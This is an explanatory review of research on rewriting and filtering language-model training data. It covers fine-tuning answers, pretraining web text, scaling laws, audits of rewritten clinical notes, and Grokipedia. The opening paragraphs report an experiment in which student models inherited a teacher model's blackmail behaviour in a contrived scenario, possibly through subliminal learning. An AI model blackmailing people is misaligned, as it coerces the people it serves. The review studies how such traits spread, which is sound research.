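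The experiments covered three traits: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. A teacher model had written the training answers, and the student model seemed to pick up date confusion and blackmail largely from that teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed both traits from the student, while deleting the same prompts and answers did not. Changing the teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

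One possible explanation is that deletion leaves the original teacher's other answers, which still carry the trait, while replacement adds examples of a different behaviour that counteract it. Engels and Nanda also consider that a filter may miss mild instances of the trait, or that the trait may spread through subliminal learning, in which data that show no sign of a trait still pass it on. They have not identified which features of the data were responsible.

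This result favours rewriting over filtering, but only when the model writing the new answers lacks the first teacher's trait, since a model that shares the trait might reproduce it. The replacement answers came from another model and were not edits of the old ones.

### Original, filtered and rewritten factual answers

For factual answers, the most informative comparison comes from *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026), which studies a side effect of fine-tuning. If the training answers contain facts that a model did not learn in pretraining, fine-tuning may train it to make confident statements about things it has not learned. Training on an entirely true answer can therefore still make the model more likely to invent facts.

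The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on several versions of a dataset of 3,468 prompts with crowd-written answers. In one version, they replaced the human answers with the model's own wherever a prompt called for factual knowledge. In another, they cut individual claims to which the model assigned a low probability. They also developed two rewriting methods.

The first, Evidence Rewrite, starts from the model's own answer. An OpenAI model splits it into claims, checks each against Wikipedia, and writes a new answer from the supported ones.

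The other method, Recall Rewrite, starts from the human answer and checks its claims against the small model's own answers. For a claim such as a person's year of birth, a stronger model writes five differently worded questions, and the small model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions produce an answer that supports it and no more than two produce an answer that contradicts it. A rewriter then removes the unknown claims, or writes a refusal if too little is left.

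Each student had to write biographies of 500 people, and a model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Supported claims | Share supported | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,061 | 36.0% | 4 |
| Model's own answers | 5,066 | 34.0% | 6 |
| Low-probability claims cut | 5,043 | 45.1% | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 3,663 | 42.3% | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 2,561 | 56.2% | 252 |

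The student model trained with Recall Rewrite wrote the most reliable biographies but refused to write half of those requested. The table implies that unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, while supported claims fell by half. Cutting low-probability claims removed about a third of the unsupported claims and almost none of the supported ones. Which method is better depends on how much harm a false statement would do. Recall Rewrite may be better for a medical reference, despite the refusals, but the simpler method of cutting claims looks better for a general assistant.

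The differences were smaller on a broader test of 500 subjects. The supported share rose from 76.6% with the original answers to 84.2% with Recall Rewrite and 81.2% with the low-probability claims cut. OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, also improved with Recall Rewrite, from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies.

The refusals came partly from the rewriter, which had put them into the training data. On three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, the Recall Rewrite student refused more of both kinds than the student trained on the original answers. In a test of following instructions, the Recall Rewrite student refused 30 of 541 requests, most of them for creative writing, where there were no facts to get wrong. Its average score on coding, mathematics and other general tests fell by only 0.9 points.

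To check that unknown facts were the cause, Becker and colleagues varied the share of known claims in the answers while keeping the prompts and the number of refusals fixed. The share of the student's biographical claims that had support was 51.8% when all the factual claims in the answers were known, 39.5% when half were known, and 39.1% when none were. Halving the number of unknown claims therefore raised the share by only 0.4 percentage points, while removing them all raised it by 12.7. This pattern may not be general, because it comes from a single small model and the answers with more known claims were also longer. If it does hold elsewhere, a rewriter that misses many of the problem claims could improve the student very little.

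A student can become more accurate even if the rewritten data are no more accurate than the originals. Recall Rewrite never checks whether a claim is true. It removes true claims that the small model hasn't learned, and keeps a false claim in the human answer if the small model has learned it too. This is false agreement, with the small model as the critic. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned false claims, but they do not report how many remained in the rewritten answers. Evidence Rewrite does check claims against an outside source, yet it produced a lower share of supported claims than Recall Rewrite, which suggests that this share depends heavily on whether the student has learned to refuse.

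### Results on general instruction data

Experiments on broader collections of questions and answers show modest and uneven effects. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) tested rewriting as a defence against poisoned data, but it also trained four models on a clean instruction dataset, using the original answers and several rewritten versions. One type of rewriting raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for following instructions by 8.1 points. The same method, like simple paraphrasing, lowered the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A rewritten dataset that helps one model may therefore not help a smaller one.

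Filtering has mixed effects too. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a mathematics and search model, compares a broad filter, which kept 1.83 million fine-tuning examples, with a stricter one that kept 1.15 million. The stricter filter raised the average score over six tests from 67.98 to 68.83. It improved the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks by 3.5 points but lowered the score in competition-style mathematics by 2.2 points. The mathematics score may have fallen because the filter discarded hard but useful problems, though the comparison does not establish this.

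Developers can also revise first and filter afterwards. In *Beyond Sample-Level Feedback* (2025), a small OpenAI model compared revised answers with the originals, and the researchers kept only the revisions it preferred. A student model trained on 4,000 of these did about as well as one trained on the full set, which was more than twice as large. Filtering therefore saves training time, but the result does not show that the rejected revisions were harmful. Performance dropped slightly without them, which suggested to the researchers that some were still useful.

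A filter can do more if it has access to the source. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), the revisions came from people who edited model-written summaries of hospital stays. Some of their edits added information that the patient's record did not support, and the researchers removed varying shares of these edits before fine-tuning. The more they removed, the better the record supported the student's summaries, while the summaries stayed about as close to the reference versions. One student's summaries averaged 177 to 220 words, up from 109 before training, so it had not become more accurate simply by writing less. Unsupported edits can still be true, since a doctor may know something that nobody wrote down, but a student that sees only the record would have to guess such details. Learning to guess is the same side effect that Becker and colleagues found in general factual answers.

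## Pretraining experiments on rewritten web text

Developers also rewrite the web pages they use for pretraining, but usually without asking a critic to look for errors. They want more good training text than the web supplies. According to *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025), quality filters sometimes discard up to 99% of the pages a developer collects.

### Changing the form of a page or changing its claims

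A developer starts with a set of source pages, often ones that an automatic classifier has rated as educational. A rewriter model rewrites each page according to an instruction, such as to turn it into a tutorial or an encyclopedia article. The developer sometimes filters the results, then mixes them with original web pages and trains a student model on the mixture.

Most of these instructions concern the form of the text. Suppose a page gives the height of Mount Everest as 8,489 metres instead of 8,849. If the instruction is to restate the page as questions and answers, a faithful rewriter will ask how high Everest is and answer 8,489 metres. The new text is clearer but repeats the error. To correct it, the rewriter would have to know the right figure and be free to substitute it, and a rewriter with that freedom could also replace right figures with wrong ones.

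Developers differ in how much freedom they give the rewriting model. In one instruction for Nemotron-CC, a large dataset, the chip company Nvidia told the model to include only information from the original text. Nguyen and colleagues told Llama 3.3 70B to treat each page as a draft, work out its purpose, plan a better version and write it, adding detail where the draft lacked it. This is closer to critique and revision than paraphrasing is, but the researchers asked for better reasoning and formatting and did not mention checking facts in their instruction.

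### FinePhrase and the effect of format

Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, compared a dozen rewriting instructions while keeping the source pages, the rewriter and the amount of training the same. They used the results to build a dataset called FinePhrase. They usually took pages from FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages with high scores for educational quality, and rewrote them with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. For each instruction, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student from scratch on about 21 billion tokens, half of them rewrites and half original FineWeb-HQ pages, and averaged its scores on 12 tests.

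| Training data | Average | Questions about a passage | School science | Academic subjects | Trivia | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM, the best web collection | 13.77 | 42.56 | 15.26 | 12.78 | 13.76 | 10.87 |
| FineWeb-HQ, the source pages | 11.82 | 34.54 | 17.31 | 12.15 | 11.62 | 10.85 |
| With Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 | 42.90 | 19.46 | 13.52 | 11.77 | 10.41 |
| With maths problems | 15.31 | 53.81 | 20.73 | 14.37 | 14.50 | 12.36 |
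| With tables | 14.83 | 47.37 | 22.76 | 14.66 | 15.45 | 11.24 |

The rewrites were made from FineWeb-HQ. Rewriting its pages as maths problems with worked solutions raised scores by 3.5 points over the original pages and beat DCLM, the best web collection, by 1.5. Wikipedia-style paraphrase gained 1.3 points over the originals but fell short of DCLM. So paraphrase alone produced more than a third of the maths format's gain over the originals, and the other 2.2 points depended on the rewriting instruction. Paraphrase may have helped because the prose was cleaner or because the student model was trained on similar material in more than one style.

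The student's score does not seem to have depended on faithfulness to the source. When the instruction was only to continue the page in the same style, which produces new text rather than a restatement, the student scored 13.73, better than with paraphrases.

This favours format over correction as the explanation, with two reservations. First, changing the format also adds content, since a page rewritten as a maths problem contains calculations that the original did not. Second, none of the instructions asked the rewriter to correct anything, so the experiment could not measure how much correction would help. That would require training one student on rewrites with their errors repaired and another on rewrites in the same format with the errors left in.

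The results by task also show that the averages are a limited measure of knowledge. More than half of the maths format's lead over DCLM came from one test, SQuAD, in which models answer questions about a passage. Rewrites that contain questions and answers are good practice for such a test. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing the general quality of the data with its resemblance to the tests.

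General knowledge did improve. On school science and academic subjects, the paraphrase format gained about three-fifths as much as the maths format. Some of the lead over DCLM in science came from the choice of pages, because FineWeb-HQ was already ahead before any rewriting. On trivia questions, which depend most directly on remembered facts, paraphrase barely changed the score, while maths problems and tables raised it by about 3 and 4 points respectively. A maths problem is unlikely to contain more trivia than the page it came from, so the student may have become better at producing short answers without learning many more facts.

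### Larger rewriters and wrong sums

With the maths format, the average score rose from 13.80 for a rewriter with 270 million parameters to 15.31 for one with 1 billion. Rewriters with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters scored slightly lower, at 15.06, 14.68 and 14.76. In a separate check, repeated runs with different random starting points had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49, so the differences above 1 billion parameters are mostly close to noise. Larger students, with up to 6.2 billion parameters, did not benefit from large rewriters any more consistently. Nguyen and colleagues' long instruction was an exception, and worked better with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter than with a 1-billion one.

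Scores on individual tests suggest that a rewriter's accuracy matters. The school maths score rose with every increase in the rewriter's size, from 10.60 to 14.30. Larger models probably made fewer mistakes in the worked solutions, which would help most on a test where one wrong step makes the answer wrong. The SQuAD score fell from 53.81 with the 1-billion-parameter rewriter to 42.08 with the largest one, which outweighed the gain in maths and lowered the average slightly.

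Niklaus and colleagues also checked the arithmetic in 10,000 maths rewrites from each of six small models. SmolLM2, which comes from the researchers' own company, Hugging Face, got only 57.3% of its equations right, the lowest share of the six. In addition, 23% of its supposed maths problems contained no digits. Qwen 3 did best, with 78.9% of equations right. Yet across four formats, student models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites averaged 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's.

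The researchers think variety explains the difference, because about three-quarters of Qwen's maths problems began with the same ten characters. That is plausible, but SmolLM2 had also been trained on rewriting tasks, and the two models differ in many other ways. A developer choosing among the six models by average test score would have picked SmolLM2, the one with the most faulty arithmetic. Niklaus and colleagues chose it to write all 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase.

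The published samples contain some errors. One sample, a list of questions and answers about heart monitors, defines cardiac output, the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute, as "cardiac stroke volume and cardiac output combined". This is circular; cardiac output is stroke volume multiplied by heart rate. The sample appears without its source page, so the error may already have been in the source page, but nothing in the process would have removed it.

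### Good and poor source pages

Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2026), in *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier*, asked whether rewriting can make poor pages useful for training. They used two 10-billion-token sets of Portuguese web text, one with high scores for educational or scientific content and one with low scores. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rewrote every page in four styles: simple, encyclopedic, technical, and question-and-answer. The researchers then continued pretraining Llama 2 7B, a mainly English model, on each set with and without the rewrites. They tested the resulting models on 44 Portuguese tasks, using a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

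Rewriting added 3.4 points when the sources were good and 0.5 when they were poor. The larger gain is partly due to the comparison model's score, which fell from a peak of 38.5 to 37.7. The gain over that peak was 2.5 points.

The decline may have come from repetition. The models trained with rewrites had about 40 billion tokens of distinct text, while the others went through the same 10 billion several times. Almeida and colleagues argue that if extra text were the whole explanation, it should have helped just as much with poor sources. This is reasonable but not decisive, because four new versions of a page with little content may not add much. Each result also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary by chance. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the pattern mostly disappeared, and unmodified poor text did as well as rewritten good text.

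The English experiments give the main finding some support. When Niklaus and colleagues added tutorials made from good pages to those pages, the student's average score rose by 2.5 points. Doing the same with poor pages raised it by 0.8. But when they combined good pages with tutorials made from poor ones, the student scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 on good pages alone. So rewritten poor pages can be useful as long as the rest of the mixture is good.

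In the Portuguese study, however, rewriting good sources lowered the general knowledge score from 48.2 to 44.8. Almeida and colleagues suggest that the rewriter sometimes distorted facts. It may also have left facts out, in which case the student would have been trained on them less often than a student trained several times on the original page. The drop may also be due to chance, since each experiment was run only once. Telling distortion from omission would require comparing the rewrites with their sources fact by fact, as researchers have done for clinical notes.

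### Better test scores with unchecked claims

Nguyen and colleagues found improvements where the Portuguese study found a decline. They started from a pool of web pages that had passed only basic checks and used a classifier to select the best tenth. They also had Llama rewrite every page in the pool and used another classifier to select the best tenth of the rewrites. They then trained student models on the selected originals, with and without the selected rewrites.

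For 7-billion-parameter students, the rewrites raised the average over 22 tasks from 42.0% to 44.5%, while filtering a pool of web pages twice as large reached 42.5%. At 1 billion parameters, relaxing the filter to keep the best fifth of the original pages instead of the best tenth lowered the score from 28.9% to 28.2%, while adding rewrites to the best tenth raised it to 29.9%. The differences are small, but they come from a direct comparison of filtering and rewriting on the same pool, and rewriting did better at every size tested.

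The researchers worried that the rewriter might have introduced false claims, so they also tested the students' factual knowledge. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, the 7-billion-parameter student's score rose from 23.4% to 26.6% by one scoring method and from 36.1% to 40.6% by another. Its score on a group of world-knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%. The 3-billion-parameter student also improved on all three measures.

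These results need not conflict with the Portuguese ones. The Portuguese project used a rewriter the same size as its student and told it to preserve each page's content. In *Recycling the Web*, the rewriter was ten times the size of the largest student and could add information from its own training. The student could therefore have learned from those additions even if the rewriter corrected no errors in the original pages.

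In one published example, the rewriter turned a spam page into a tidy guide with three methods for putting a spreadsheet into Microsoft's note-taking program, including which tabs and menus to click. The page was made of nonsense sentences scattered with search phrases such as "insert excel into onenote", so the rewriter had added all of the instructions. They may be right, but they can't be checked against the page, and only someone who knows the software could tell. The classifier that selected the rewrites could not detect such errors either, because the researchers had trained it to recognise text that resembles good explanations and answers, not to check whether it was true.

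Benchmark scores are an indirect measure of such errors because they combine gains and losses. Suppose a test covers 1,000 facts and a student trained on original pages gets 400 right. Training on rewrites adds 100 correct answers but replaces 60 of the original ones with false ones. The score rises from 40% to 44% despite the 60 new errors. A test also covers only a small fraction of what billions of pages contain. A large rewriter is likely to recognize popular misconceptions, while tests will probably never cover a wrong menu command or a wrong date in local history.

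### How much rewritten text to use

Roberts and colleagues tackled the question of quantity with a scaling law, a formula that predicts how well a model will do from the size of the model and its data. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, added the share of rewrites to the usual formula. They measured performance in bits per byte, which shows how well a model predicts a piece of text it has not seen:

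bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives to the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

Lower scores are better. In English a byte is roughly one character, so a score of 1 means the model was, on average, as uncertain at each character as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

When original text is plentiful, the predicted score for a model with *N* parameters, trained on *D* tokens of which a share *R* are rewrites, is

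*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*(*R*)

The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. *E*(*R*) is what would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, and it depends on the mixture. For mixtures that contain a fair amount of both kinds of text, the fitted version is close to

*E*(*R*) ≈ constant − 0.0241 × ln(1 − *R*) − 0.0113 × ln(*R*)

The term with ln(1 − *R*) represents the harm from removing original text, which grows steeply as the last of it disappears. The term with ln(*R*) represents the benefit of adding rewrites, which grows fastest with the first few. Their sum is lowest when *R* is 0.0113 / (0.0241 + 0.0113), or about 32%. Roughly speaking, the two coefficients represent how much of the test text each kind of training text covers better, and the best mixture matches those proportions.

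Rewriting also takes computing power, which Roberts and colleagues counted in their budgets. Producing a rewritten token takes about 4 operations per parameter of the rewriter, and training on a token takes about 6 per parameter of the student. Their rewriter, SmolLM2, has 1.7 billion parameters. Producing a rewritten token therefore takes about four times as much computation as training on it for a student of around 300 million parameters, but only about 5% as much for a student of 22 billion. That is why the estimated best share rose from under 10% at the smallest budget to 32% at the largest.

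The researchers fitted the formula mostly to small runs and tested it on much larger ones. They trained four student models with 22 billion parameters each, on data containing 0%, 32%, 50% and 100% rewritten text. The 32% model had the lowest average loss across 16 sources of text, at 0.983 bits per byte compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on original text. Its loss was within 1.1% of the formula's prediction.

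Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had arrived at nearly the same proportion by trial and error in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, for which they trained more than 1,000 models. Their best mixtures contained about 30% rephrased text. At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text needed a fifth to a tenth as much training as web text alone to reach the same score. Rephrased text on its own did no better than web text. An 8-billion-parameter rewriter was more useful than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no more useful than the 8-billion one.

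Niklaus and colleagues, by contrast, got their best average scores with 60% to 80% rewrites. The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues scored how well models predicted ordinary text, which original pages resemble more than rewrites do, while most of the FinePhrase tests consist of questions. Roberts and colleagues also found that the best share of rewrites depended on the test. For question answering, it approached 77% as budgets grew, and for maths and code it reached 100%.

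At the largest budget, training on rewrites alone instead of original text alone improved the maths score from 1.33 to 0.80 bits per byte, even though SmolLM2 got so many equations wrong. Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts every character of a correct solution, including the notation and the standard phrases between the steps. A model can learn how solutions are usually written from examples with wrong sums in them, and the original pages, from an educational web collection, contained less good mathematical text than SmolLM2 had trained on.

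### Can a student surpass its rewriter?

The largest student trained with 32% rewrites beat its rewriter, SmolLM2, on 10 of the 16 text sources with about a tenth of the training compute. This counts against the idea that a rewriter's ability sets a hard ceiling on its student's. However, the student had 13 times as many parameters as SmolLM2, and two-thirds of its training text was original. The matching run with no rewrites already beat SmolLM2 on six of the sources, so the rewrites account for the other four, where the student won by 0.002 to 0.008 bits per byte. Averaged over all 16 sources, SmolLM2 was still slightly ahead, at 0.972 bits per byte compared with the student's 0.983.

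Another experiment by Roberts and colleagues is more convincing. They pretrained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of web text in a single pass and briefly fine-tuned it on 4,000 rewrites by a stronger model. They then had it rewrite the same 5 billion tokens and trained a student of the same size on both versions. The rewriter had little information that was not already in the text. Even so, at every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the students trained with rewrites predicted general text better than the best student trained on the originals alone, and better than the rewriter.

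The benefit was less reliable for question answering. The 3-billion-parameter student did best without rewrites until the budget was large enough for more than six passes over the original text. The smallest student did best on original text alone at seven of the eight budgets. Rewrites from a model with no extra knowledge seem to help mainly by letting the student train longer before repetition does harm.

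These results don't show that the rewriter's errors disappear. Suppose a 500-character paragraph contains a year, and a student that once gave the right year a probability of 50% now gives it 1% because the rewriter always got it wrong. The error adds about 5.6 bits to the student's loss, or 0.011 bits per byte over the paragraph. That equals the average gap between the student and SmolLM2, and a slight improvement in predicting the other words would cancel it out. A student can therefore surpass its rewriter overall while repeating the rewriter's mistakes on particular facts. It can also beat the rewriter on a text source without distinguishing true statements from false ones, because predicting a popular falsehood that appears in the source improves its score.

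### Model collapse and the role of original text

Researchers have described model collapse as a decline in quality when successive generations of models train on the output of earlier ones and gradually lose rare words and ideas. Its standard form requires repeated rounds of training with too little original text to replace what is lost. All of the experiments above used a single round of rewriting, so they cannot rule out model collapse.

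Some theoretical work predicts harm from even one round of training on synthetic data, even if only 1% of the data is synthetic. Kang and colleagues found no such harm from rephrased web pages, but they did find it from textbook chapters that a model wrote from keywords. Training on these chapters alone gave notably worse results than training on web text, and small models did best when the chapters made up less than 5% of the mixture. This is probably because a rewrite keeps much of the variety of its source page, while the variety in a chapter written from a few keywords has to come from the generator.

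Original text still helps when the rewrites are good. In the FinePhrase experiments, replacing half of the tutorial rewrites with original pages raised the average score from 12.32 to 14.30. The same change improved every other format, though maths gained only 0.11 points. Much of the gain came from tests of everyday common sense. Original pages also contained a wider range of word combinations than any of the four kinds of rewrite that Nguyen and colleagues examined. Text that no model has written or altered is becoming harder to find, and Roberts and colleagues discarded every page collected in 2023 or later to reduce the amount of model-written text in their original data.

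Mixing in original text also offers some protection against a rewriter's factual errors, but only if the mixture includes the originals of the pages that the rewriter got wrong. In *Recycling the Web*, about 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages whose originals the filter had discarded. For those pages, the student trained only on the rewrite, without the original to counteract any errors.

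## Audits that compare rewritten text with its source

Comparing a rewrite with its source can show what the rewriter dropped and what it added, whereas benchmark scores combine the effects of both. Researchers compare the two texts claim by claim, usually using a language model to read most of the material.

### How an audit counts claims

The auditor first splits both texts into atomic claims, each stating a single fact. A sentence about a patient who has had intermittent shortness of breath for two years becomes three claims: the patient has shortness of breath, it is intermittent, and it has lasted two years. The auditor then checks each claim in the rewrite against the source, and each claim in the source against the rewrite. This gives two measures:

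fact precision = claims in the rewrite that the source supports / all claims in the rewrite

fact recall = claims in the source that the rewrite keeps / all claims in the source

Suppose a note contains five claims: the patient is 70, has a cough, has had it for two weeks, smokes, and is allergic to penicillin. The rewrite describes "a 70-year-old former smoker with a cough". The note supports two of the rewrite's three claims, so precision is 67%. The rewrite keeps two of the note's five claims, so recall is 40%. Changing "smokes" to "former smoker" lowers both figures because it replaces a true claim with an unsupported one. Leaving out the allergy could do the patient the most harm, but it lowers only recall, so a developer who checked only precision would not notice the omission.

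Both figures measure how closely a rewrite matches its source, not whether it is true, so a rewriter that corrects a mistake in the source looks worse on both. The method therefore suits rewriters meant to preserve a text. An auditor judging a rewriter meant to correct errors also needs evidence from outside the source.

### What small models left out of clinical notes

Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, rewrote 4.6 million notes from MIMIC, a collection of anonymised hospital records. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and asked for a varied paraphrase in high-quality English. Each model rewrote the notes twice, once whole and once in chunks of about 150 words.

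Checking the claims in a single long note could take more than 500 calls to the checking model, so the researchers audited only 25 notes, five of them longer than 2,000 words, and only the rewrites by Llama and Mistral.

| Rewriter and notes | Fact precision | Fact recall | Claims per rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, all 25 notes, whole | 0.90 | 0.59 | 68 |
| Llama, five long notes, whole | 0.90 | 0.31 | 101 |
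| Llama, five long notes, in chunks | 0.87 | 0.79 | 297 |
| Mistral, all 25 notes, whole | 0.97 | 0.81 | 105 |
| Mistral, five long notes, whole | 0.96 | 0.72 | 186 |
| Mistral, five long notes, in chunks | 0.94 | 0.78 | 251 |

Llama omitted about two-fifths of the claims in an average note and more than two-thirds of those in a long one, but about 90% of what it wrote had support. Omitting this much might also help explain why general knowledge fell after rewriting in the Portuguese pretraining experiment.

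Rewriting notes in chunks recovered most of the lost claims but also introduced more unsupported ones. Llama's precision fell only slightly, but over a much longer list of claims. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 10 unsupported claims in a long note rewritten whole and 39 in one rewritten in chunks, which also has more than 160 additional supported claims. For Mistral, which had omitted less when rewriting whole notes, unsupported claims rose from about 8 to 16. A model that sees only one chunk may fill a gap with a plausible guess when the correct information is elsewhere in the note.

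The length of the rewrites was a poor guide to their completeness. Llama's chunked rewrites of the whole collection totaled 2.24 billion words, compared with 1.4 billion in the originals, but they left out about a fifth of the claims in the long notes that the researchers audited.

### The kinds of error in the rewrites

One of the researchers, who had a background in medical informatics, sorted a sample of the unsupported claims by type. The most common fault was misreading the clinical context. In one rewrite, an MRI scan had confirmed a stroke-like injury that was described only as likely in the note. In another, occupational therapy had cleared a patient for discharge, when it was actually physical therapy that had done so.

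Other errors involved numbers or timing. One rewrite listed a patient's blood pressure reading of 142 as breaths per minute, and another changed a current smoker to a former one. Some rewrites also contained invented details. One included the name "Mr. John Doe", although the records contain no names, and another listed iron supplements for a patient who had only had a blood test related to iron.

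Most of these sentences would look normal in a medical record, so a reviewer without the original note would have little reason to question them. A breathing rate of 142 is an exception, and a simple check for impossible values would catch it.

Google's Gemini 2.5, which both split the notes into claims and judged them, also made mistakes. Two of the 20 flagged claims that the researchers published were correct. They did not publish a similar review of claims that Gemini had accepted. If Gemini misread medical shorthand in the same way as the rewriter, it would have counted the error as supported.

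With only five long notes, one unusual note could also have shifted the averages considerably. But whole-note rewriting greatly reduced Llama's recall, and tests on far more patients pointed in the same direction.

### How broad tests can miss the loss

Liu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original notes and on each set of rewrites, then tested each classifier on the same kind of text it was trained on. Three of the four tasks were broad: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether they would return within 30 days, and which of 369 billing groups their stay belonged to. The researchers found no clear difference between original and rewritten notes on these three tasks.

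Predictions of death in hospital scored about 0.87 with both the original notes and Llama's whole-note rewrites, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Such predictions can rely on many overlapping signs that a patient is very ill, so losing some of them may not matter.

The readmission test was less reassuring because scores varied so much between runs that it could have missed a real loss. The average score was 0.56 with Qwen's whole-note rewrites and about 0.63 with the originals, but the margins of error overlapped.

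The fourth task was to assign diagnosis codes to patients, often several each, from a list of nearly 8,000. A single missing detail can remove the only evidence for a code. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of assigned codes that were correct with the share of correct codes that the classifier assigned.

| Rewriter | Original notes | Rewritten whole | Rewritten in chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
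| Llama | 56.4 | 45.8 | 53.9 |
| Mistral | 56.4 | 52.2 | 54.9 |
| Qwen | 56.4 | 45.2 | 51.9 |

The researchers describe the loss from whole-note rewriting as 4% to 10%, but these figures are F1 points. The classifiers lost 7% to 20% of their original scores. A developer who ran only the three broad tests could have concluded that the rewrites were as good as the originals.

Rewriting the rewrites made the coding problem worse. Over five rounds, coding scores declined gradually while readmission scores stayed about the same.

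The rewrites were more useful when added to the originals. Adding Mistral's chunked versions to the original training notes raised the overall coding score only from 56.4 to 57.0, but raised the score for 391 rare codes from 3.6 to 10.4. The originals still contained any details the rewriter had dropped, and the rewrites gave the classifier more examples of rare conditions.

All three rewriters were small and are now old. Two other models from the same period, Gemma 2 and the larger Mixtral, gave similar coding results, but the researchers did not test a leading model. Current models handle long documents better and would probably omit less.

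### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

In June 2025, Elon Musk promised an update to Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI, that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", Gold reported for CNN in *Elon Musk isn’t happy with his AI chatbot*. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Grok would add missing information and delete errors, and xAI would then retrain the model on the result.

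Musk's reason was that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". He described the method on a podcast that September. According to TelecomLive's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, Grok would decide what on a page was true, partly true, false or missing, then rewrite the page accordingly. Musk gave Wikipedia as an example but said the method also applied to books and websites. This goes further than paraphrase because the rewriter is supposed to change the claims.

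The dispute before the announcement shows why critics were worried. Grok, citing government data, had told a user that more political violence since 2016 had come from the right than from the left. Musk called this "objectively false" and said Grok was repeating the established media. He then asked users to send in "divisive facts" for training. Axios' *Musk's thumb on history's scale* (2025) warned that steering models in this way could make a technology already known for convincing mistakes more dangerous. The Decoder also reported that an xAI employee had earlier instructed Grok to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI confirmed the change but said it was unauthorised.

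Musk's complaint about the source material has some basis. *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025) points to a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning American politicians in more positive terms than right-leaning ones. The study called this suggestive evidence of bias. Even if Wikipedia does have this bias, a rewriter can introduce a different slant while removing it.

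### How Grokipedia changed Wikipedia's articles

xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, on 27 October 2025. Musk said that Grok had gone through the top million Wikipedia articles to "add, modify and delete", and that it had researched the rest of the internet to correct mistakes and add context.

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) made the most complete comparison at launch in *What did Elon change?*, which covered 883,858 articles, nearly all of Grokipedia. They split the articles into short passages and used a model to score how similar each passage was in meaning to its closest match in Wikipedia. The 56% of articles that carried a notice crediting Wikipedia scored 0.90 on average, and the rest scored 0.77. Triedman also worked part-time for a branch of the organisation behind Wikipedia, though the study was independent of it.

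Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that similarity scores are too coarse to find errors, since changing one word can reverse a passage's meaning and barely affect its score. But they also found exact copies. In one, an article on an Indian power station, a process meant to correct mistakes had kept Wikipedia's ungrammatical phrase "Commissioned on 1996".

Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) found in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* that Grok was more likely to rewrite pages with many references and recent disputes between editors, and more likely to copy popular pages unchanged. In a sample of 30,000 articles, Triedman and Mantzarlis found that pages in Wikipedia's highest quality classes were especially likely to be among the more heavily rewritten. By Zhang's accounting, high-quality pages are risky to rewrite, but they may still have contained the slant that Musk objected to, because a quality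 rating doesn't necessarily reflect slant.

### Checking Grokipedia's claims

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) ran the audit most similar to the one of clinical notes. They took 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited articles that also existed on Grokipedia and had a small OpenAI model extract up to ten claims from each Grokipedia version. The model then compared the claims with Wikipedia and, separately, with pages from 133 selected websites.

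| Evidence | Supported | Refuted | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| Selected websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |

Few claims contradicted the evidence, but about a fifth to a quarter had no support in it. The unsupported claims may still be true, because Grok was supposed to add missing information and the evidence may not have covered it. A correction to a Wikipedia error would count as refuted in the first row. The second row avoids this problem because the researchers excluded Wikipedia and its copies.

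The judge was also least reliable when it refuted claims. A person reviewed 99 of its verdicts based on Wikipedia, including 33 refutations, and found that at least nine of the refutations were wrong. The true rate of contradiction may therefore be lower than 1.8%, unless the judge also missed many false claims. Ten claims are also a small sample of articles that averaged more than 7,000 words.

Saeed and Razniewski checked only the claims in Grokipedia, not what it had left out, so their figures resemble fact precision. A recall audit would start from Wikipedia's claims, count how many the Grokipedia article kept, and check whether there was good reason to drop the others.

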